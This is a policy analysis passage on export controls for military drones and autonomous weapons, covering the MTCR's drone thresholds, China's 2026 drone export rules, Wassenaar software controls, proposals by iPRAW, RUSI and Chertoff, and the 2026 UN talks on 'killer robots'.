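*How Global Demand for Military Drones is Transforming International Security and Geopolitics* (Feldstein, 2023) offers another explanation, that Iran, Israel and Turkey exported more drones because theirs were cheap and increasingly capable. Later events support this. Drone Wars reports that Chinese exports of larger drones fell as Turkey took over the market. American refusals cannot easily explain this shift, since a buyer refused by the United States could go to either country.

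American refusals therefore probably helped China sell more drones sooner. They explain much less of the growth in Turkey and almost none in Israel or Iran, so the claim that they created the competitors is too strong.

### What a fair comparison would need

A proper test would examine requests for drones as well as completed sales. Researchers would need to know which countries asked the United States for a large drone, which of them it refused and why, and what each country did next. They could then compare the refused countries with approved ones that had similar enemies, budgets and aircraft industries. Governments keep most of these requests secret, and some countries never ask because they expect a refusal. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) covers transfers of military drones of every size from 1995 to September 2023, so it could show which drones countries received, but not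 which requests were refused.

Comparing sales before and after the American policy change of 2020 would not reliably measure its effect, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine 19 months later increased demand for drones almost everywhere.

Researchers would also have to measure what the drones can do. The 500 kg threshold seems to have influenced the design of drones for export, even in countries outside the regime. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* describes how the American company General Atomics designed a Category II version of the Predator for export after requests from the UAE. China claims that its export models fall just below Category I. The rule may have kept some buyers to smaller drones than they wanted, and a count of countries with armed drones would not show that effect.

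That would be a success for a rule about nuclear delivery, but it would be of little use to the soldiers and civilians whom smaller drones attack. Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones to great effect against Armenian tanks and artillery in 2020, and the TB2 carries far less than the Category I payload.

### The record on missiles

The regime has a better record on ballistic missiles than on drones. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km, and relied heavily on West European companies for the technology. Western governments tightened control over those companies, the United States pressed Argentina to stop, and the project had collapsed by the early 1990s. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993. South Africa also gave up its large rockets and joined in 1995. The regime was not the only cause, because Argentina was short of money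 and political changes in both countries made them want better relations with the West.

The controls also had serious failures. North Korea sold missiles and missile technology to Iran and Pakistan, and all three countries now have ballistic missiles that far exceed the regime's limits. The controls worked best on countries that needed technology from the partners and cared about the partners' opinion of them.

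Drones fit those conditions badly. A large ballistic missile needs specialised rocket motors, accurate guidance and factories that few countries had in 1987. A simple attack drone can fly on a small piston engine and satellite navigation, and many of its parts have civilian uses. Better guidance, propulsion and payloads are also making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles, according to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter summary from its 2026 yearbook. The summary adds that the MTCR and the other existing agreements cover only parts of the problem.

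### China's own export rules

China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the partners have not admitted it. It controls exports through its own laws, and on 18 November 2026 it brought in new rules for drones and drone parts with civilian as well as military uses. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, writing for the state-run *Global Times*, sets out the main thresholds:

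| Item | Threshold for control |
|---|---|
| Longer-endurance drones | Can fly beyond the operator's natural sight and stay up for three hours or more |
| Shorter-endurance drones | Can stay up for between 30 minutes and three hours, and can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h |
| Engines designed for drones | Include aircraft engines above 16 kW of continuous power and turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust |
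| Autopilots | Specially designed for drones |
| Radio equipment | Includes equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft |
| Spraying drones | Carry a system of more than 80 litres, or have room for one, and can navigate autonomously |

Exporters of the shorter-endurance drones can use a simpler procedure, filing the required information and obtaining a certificate before each shipment. The commerce ministry says the changes reflect recent technical and industrial developments. Some of the limits closely follow those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, which China has not joined either. But Wassenaar's limit for longer-endurance drones is one hour, so the Chinese rules are more lenient on that point.

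These criteria can catch drones and drone parts that fall far below the MTCR's 500 kg threshold. Public estimates put the Shahed-136's piston engine, for example, at about 50 horsepower (37 kW), more than twice the Chinese limit. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that some of the engines that now need a licence go into the Shaheds that Russia assembles in Tatarstan. The rules also cover certain radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors.

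Controls on parts could matter more to Russia than controls on finished drones, since it already has the design and the factory. But the Chinese government decides which licences to grant, and no other government can review its decisions. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China for the rules and asked it to enforce them strictly, but noted that they still didn't cover some critical parts of Russian drones. The rules apply only to dual-use goods, so the Chinese government can still approve the sale of an armed Wing Loong to a foreign air force.

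## What the drone case shows about controlling autonomous weapons

The history of large drones under the MTCR suggests a pessimistic argument about export controls on autonomous weapons:

1. A supplier regime defines what it controls by physical measures, such as weight and distance, and these stop matching the technology.
2. The regime works by consensus, so it cannot revise the definitions in time.
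3. A leading member then reinterprets the rule for itself.
4. Suppliers outside the regime sell what its members will not.
5. Autonomous weapons share the features that caused this, so export controls on them would go the same way.

This argument combines points from several writers, none of whom makes the whole argument. Ford, who called the MTCR "gravely out of date" for many drones, was defending a policy on drone sales. So were Dent and Rumley, who complained that China, Turkey and others had filled the gap left by American restraint. Chertoff's *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018) argues for export controls on autonomous weapons and discusses armed drones, but does not mention the MTCR. Neither does the summary of *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 study from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

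The closest work is iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), by an international panel of scientists funded by the German foreign office. It reviews the MTCR alongside three other regimes, but it appeared three months before the United States first reinterpreted the MTCR, and it treats the MTCR as a possible model rather than a warning. None of these works tests the comparison.

### Flying without a pilot and choosing a target

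Flight autonomy is the ability to fly and navigate without a pilot's commands, and targeting autonomy is the ability to choose and attack targets without such commands. A drone can have one without the other. A Shahed flies itself for hundreds of kilometres, but the basic version goes to coordinates that a person entered before launch.

Export lists already deal with flight autonomy but give it little weight. Item 19.A.3 of the MTCR Annex covers smaller and shorter-range drones that have, or can be fitted with, a spraying system of more than 20 litres. The drone must either have "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability" or be able to fly out of sight under a human operator's control. The item therefore covers autonomous and remotely piloted drones alike, because both can spray something a long way from whoever launched them.

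Whether Item 9.A.12 of the Wassenaar Arrangement covers a drone does not depend on the drone's autonomy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) sets out the American version, which covers civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's natural sight and stay airborne for a certain time. An "operator" is anyone who "initiates or commands" the flight, so a person who presses a button and walks away still counts.

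The MTCR Annex has no entry for targeting autonomy. Its nearest item, 11.A, covers imaging sensors and equipment that compares the ground below with a stored picture, which helps a missile find a place that a planner has already chosen. Wassenaar's munitions list goes further, covering military equipment for acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, the software specially designed to run it, and software that enables civilian equipment to do the same military job. Targeting software for a weapon will therefore usually need an export licence in a Wassenaar state. But the entries apply no more strictly to software that attacks on its own than to software that marks a tank on a screen for a soldier to confirm.

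### A software update

Suppose a company sells an army 200 attack drones that can each carry a 50 kg warhead for 1,000 km. A soldier watches the camera feed and picks the target. The drones fall under item 19.A.2 because of their range, and the exporting government approves the sale after an ordinary case-by-case review. A year later, the company sends the army a software update that lets a drone search an area, recognise armoured vehicles and dive at one without human approval.

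The drone stays in Category II, because its range, payload and speed have not changed.

The software update that lets the drone choose its own targets is a separate export, and the MTCR handles it better than one might expect. Item 19.D.1 covers software specially designed or modified to coordinate more than one subsystem of such a drone. The update probably qualifies, because it connects the camera to the flight controls. The drone's original approval does not extend to the update. Under the Annex's General Minimum Software Note, approval of a drone also covers the software it needs to operate safely "as originally intended" and bug fixes that do not enhance what it can do. Choosing its own targets is plainly an enhancement, so the company would have to apply again.

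The licensing officer who received the application would have no reason under the MTCR to treat the update as more serious than one that improved navigation. The regime concerns the delivery of weapons of mass destruction, which this update hardly affects. National arms export laws often let the officer consider other risks, such as the buyer violating the laws of war. But iPRAW points out that governments have not agreed how much human control the laws of war require, which makes it hard to judge when an autonomous weapon poses that risk.

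Small changes to the example would take the update outside the MTCR. If the drones had a range of 200 km, item 19.D.1 would not apply. If the army's own engineers wrote the software from publicly available code, there would be no export to license.

The company could also deliver the drones with the software already installed and call it an optional mode. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* discusses two Russian loitering munitions used or reportedly used in Ukraine, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet 3. Both apparently had an optional autonomous mode, but outsiders could not tell whether Russian forces had used it, and some analysts doubted that the KUB-BLA could operate autonomously at all.

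The line is even harder to draw for civilian drones. Many consumer models can already follow a person or car that the owner marks on a screen, and the code that does this for a film crew is similar to code that would do it for an attacker. Lester (2026), in *BIS eases US export controls on drones*, reports that since August 2026 much American software for civilian drones, including updates to operating software, has needed no export licence for most destinations. An update that makes a camera drone better at following a moving car may not need one, though an update designed for attacking people still should.

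### What export controls could reach

iPRAW asked more generally what a regime would have to control. It examined Wassenaar, the MTCR, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and divided an autonomous weapon into four elements:

| Element | What the regimes covered in 2020 | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Weapons, sensors, processors and other parts | Parts that matter for autonomy have many other uses, so controls on them are not specific to it |
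| Software | Programs for listed weapons, and some military simulation and command software | Software as the thing that makes a weapon autonomous |
| Know-how | How to build or assemble certain machines | How to design and use autonomous functions |
| Data | Technical information about listed goods | Labelled data for training machine-learning systems |

The judgement on software is right in that no entry was aimed at autonomy, though the munitions list is worded broadly and covers more than the table suggests. A harder problem is that developers publish much of the relevant software openly and want it to spread. iPRAW suggested open-source licences that would oblige users to document what they did with the code and keep a human in charge, but conceded that this would be "quite challenging". Armies at war and armed groups seem to have little reason to comply.

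Changes since 2020 have not closed these gaps. The August 2026 US rule loosened controls on drone software, and China's new controls on autopilots cover flight but not target selection.

Chertoff was more hopeful, partly because he aimed only to keep autonomous weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. He proposed adding the weapons and their critical components to Wassenaar's lists, because negotiating a new regime would take too long. He thought the weapons met Wassenaar's criteria for listing: no other regime controlled them, few countries outside Wassenaar or without similar rules were developing them, governments could control their export, and careful drafters could define them. He argued that an export list could even use a broader definition than a ban, because governments that accept the list agree only to monitor sales, not to give up the weapons.

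Chertoff knew that a control on code could go badly wrong. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on surveillance software, worded so broadly that they threatened the tools researchers use to find and fix security flaws. Its members did not agree on substantial corrections until December 2017. Chertoff blamed careless drafting and thought that physical weapons would be easier to define. He would have excluded purely digital weapons from control because anyone attacked with one can copy it.

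The obvious objection to Chertoff's plan is that a group can buy a commercial drone and modify it. He replied that blueprints and algorithms are not enough without tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from working with a technology. He pointed to a drug cartel's drone that carried its bomb on a string, and to ISIS hackers who bought their tools because they could not write them.

Six years later, RUSI concluded nearly the opposite about simple autonomous weapons, judging that non-state groups could already get the software, hardware and expertise to make one that barely works. RUSI's judgement is more convincing for crude weapons, partly because it is more recent and the tools have become easier to use. Chertoff's point may still hold for weapons that must work reliably against a defended target.

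RUSI divides autonomous weapons into three classes by sophistication. "Minimum viable product" weapons, made from homemade and commercial parts, are the most likely to spread but are fragile and do little individually against a modern military. "Military off the shelf" weapons are already spreading quickly to anyone with enough money, and could have a large effect when used in large numbers. "Boutique" weapons are expensive systems that a few countries are developing against specific targets, such as part of an enemy's deterrent. They would be the most destabilising but are unlikely to spread beyond the wealthiest states.

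This division suggests that export controls could matter most for off-the-shelf weapons. Such controls can do little about a weapon that a group builds in a workshop, and states rarely want to sell their most secret systems anyway. Off-the-shelf weapons are sold in the kind of market where the MTCR's rule on drones came under pressure, with several countries competing for the same customers. One-way attack drones and loitering munitions now dominate military drone exports, although many of them cannot choose their own targets.

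### How well the comparison holds

The MTCR named drones from the start, but its physical thresholds proved too broad because they also covered large aircraft that buyers wanted for conventional war. For autonomous weapons, the same thresholds would be too narrow, because a small drone that picks its own targets can fall below all of them. Exporters would not need to reinterpret the regime to sell such a drone. The drone case therefore shows more about what might happen after governments agreed a strict control on autonomous weapons than about how hard it would be to agree one.

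A consensus body can sometimes revise its rules in time. The MTCR's partners have amended the Annex many times. According to WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*, they did so even at the Auckland plenary, where the American proposal on slow drones failed. But the one item marked as changed in the March 2024 version concerns maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in rockets. Members seem to reach consensus on changes they see as technical, but not on changes that affect what an important member can sell or use. A control on autonomous weapons would be much more like the drone proposal than the steel change.

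Agreed changes also take time to reach national law. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the European Union adopted the March 2024 Annex in a list it amended in November 2025, some twenty months later. That delay hardly matters for steel, but it would matter a good deal for software that a company updates every few weeks.

A regime designed for autonomous weapons would avoid the MTCR's mismatch of a nuclear rule applied to conventional weapons, but its members might still loosen its controls at home. The United States has done so with drone controls under Wassenaar, which was designed for conventional arms and dual-use goods. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the relevant controls "have not kept pace" with the commercial drone market, and let drones that could fly for less than an hour go to most Wassenaar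 countries without a licence. The rule of August 2026 raised the limit for national security controls to three hours, as Lester reports, although the limit in Wassenaar's item 9.A.12 is one hour. Both rules carried out a presidential order of June 2025 on American drone exports.

The argument is also wrong about the order of events, since China was already selling armed drones before the United States loosened its policy, and it leaves out Turkey, a competing exporter that belongs to the regime. The distinction between members and outsiders would matter even less for autonomous weapons. Russia, as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, could block a new entry on the arrangement's control lists, and any entry that did pass would not bind China or Iran, which are not members.

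The comparison with drones is too optimistic in one respect, because transfers of software are harder to detect than transfers of aircraft. A Reaper is about 11 metres long and needs a runway, a ground station and a trained crew, so analysts can usually find out who has bought one, but they cannot count copies of a program. When the United States loosened its drone policy, other governments could see the policy and then the aircraft. If a supplier quietly approved targeting updates for its customers, other governments might find out only by examining wreckage, or might never find out.

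### Other ways to write the rule

The most direct alternative is to control the function itself by listing any weapon that can select and attack targets without human control. iPRAW considers this possible but warns that such functions are hard to define and verify. A partial solution could follow the MTCR, which judges a drone by the load it could carry rather than the load its maker advertises. A list could likewise count a weapon as autonomous if it has such a mode, even if the buyer promises not to use it. Licences could then require fresh approval for any update that changes whether a human chooses the target, much as the General Minimum Software Note already does for updates that enhance a drone. This would cover the company in the example, but not an army that writes its own software.

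Controls based on the recipient avoid the problem of definition because they depend on who is buying. The United States already uses them for some drones. Since January 2026, American exporters have been able to send certain long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers to close allies without an individual licence, if the drones stay below the Category I threshold and the exporters meet notification and reporting requirements. Lists of approved recipients can easily keep up with new technology, but suppliers have different allies. If every member of a regime could supply autonomous weapons to its own allies, the regime would slow their spread only to countries that no member wants to help.

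End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the product. The American rule of August 2026 kept them for drones with less than three hours' endurance and for the associated software, so some sales to military users still need a licence even though the drones themselves mostly do not. iPRAW also saw promise in the Australia Group's catch-all clause, which can require a licence for unlisted goods that might contribute to a forbidden weapon. This approach suits cameras, processors and general-purpose software, since the same product can go into a tractor or a weapon. It suits finished weapons less well, because their end use is always military. The concern with finished weapons is how much control soldiers will keep when they use them, and iPRAW observes that a seller cannot guarantee this at the time of sale.

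Rules on use would apply to soldiers directly, including those of countries that make their own weapons. iPRAW concluded that export controls can support such rules but cannot replace them. It also warned that a treaty that left each country to check its own compliance could erode if autonomous weapons spread freely. Using both therefore makes more sense than using either alone. The treaty would set the required level of human control, and licensing officers would refuse buyers who were unlikely to comply.

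### The UN talks

No such treaty exists yet. On 21 November 2026, states at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that 128 states took part and that the deal fell well short of the binding ban many of them wanted. Human Rights Watch called the results "disappointing".

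Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, weakened the agreement and left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The United States and Russia could also block a control on autonomous weapons at Wassenaar, where decisions need consensus. A non-binding text could still help export officials if it contained an agreed definition. The Wassenaar Arrangement noted after its December 2025 plenary that its experts and the MTCR's have informal contacts about their lists, so a definition agreed at the UN could reach both.
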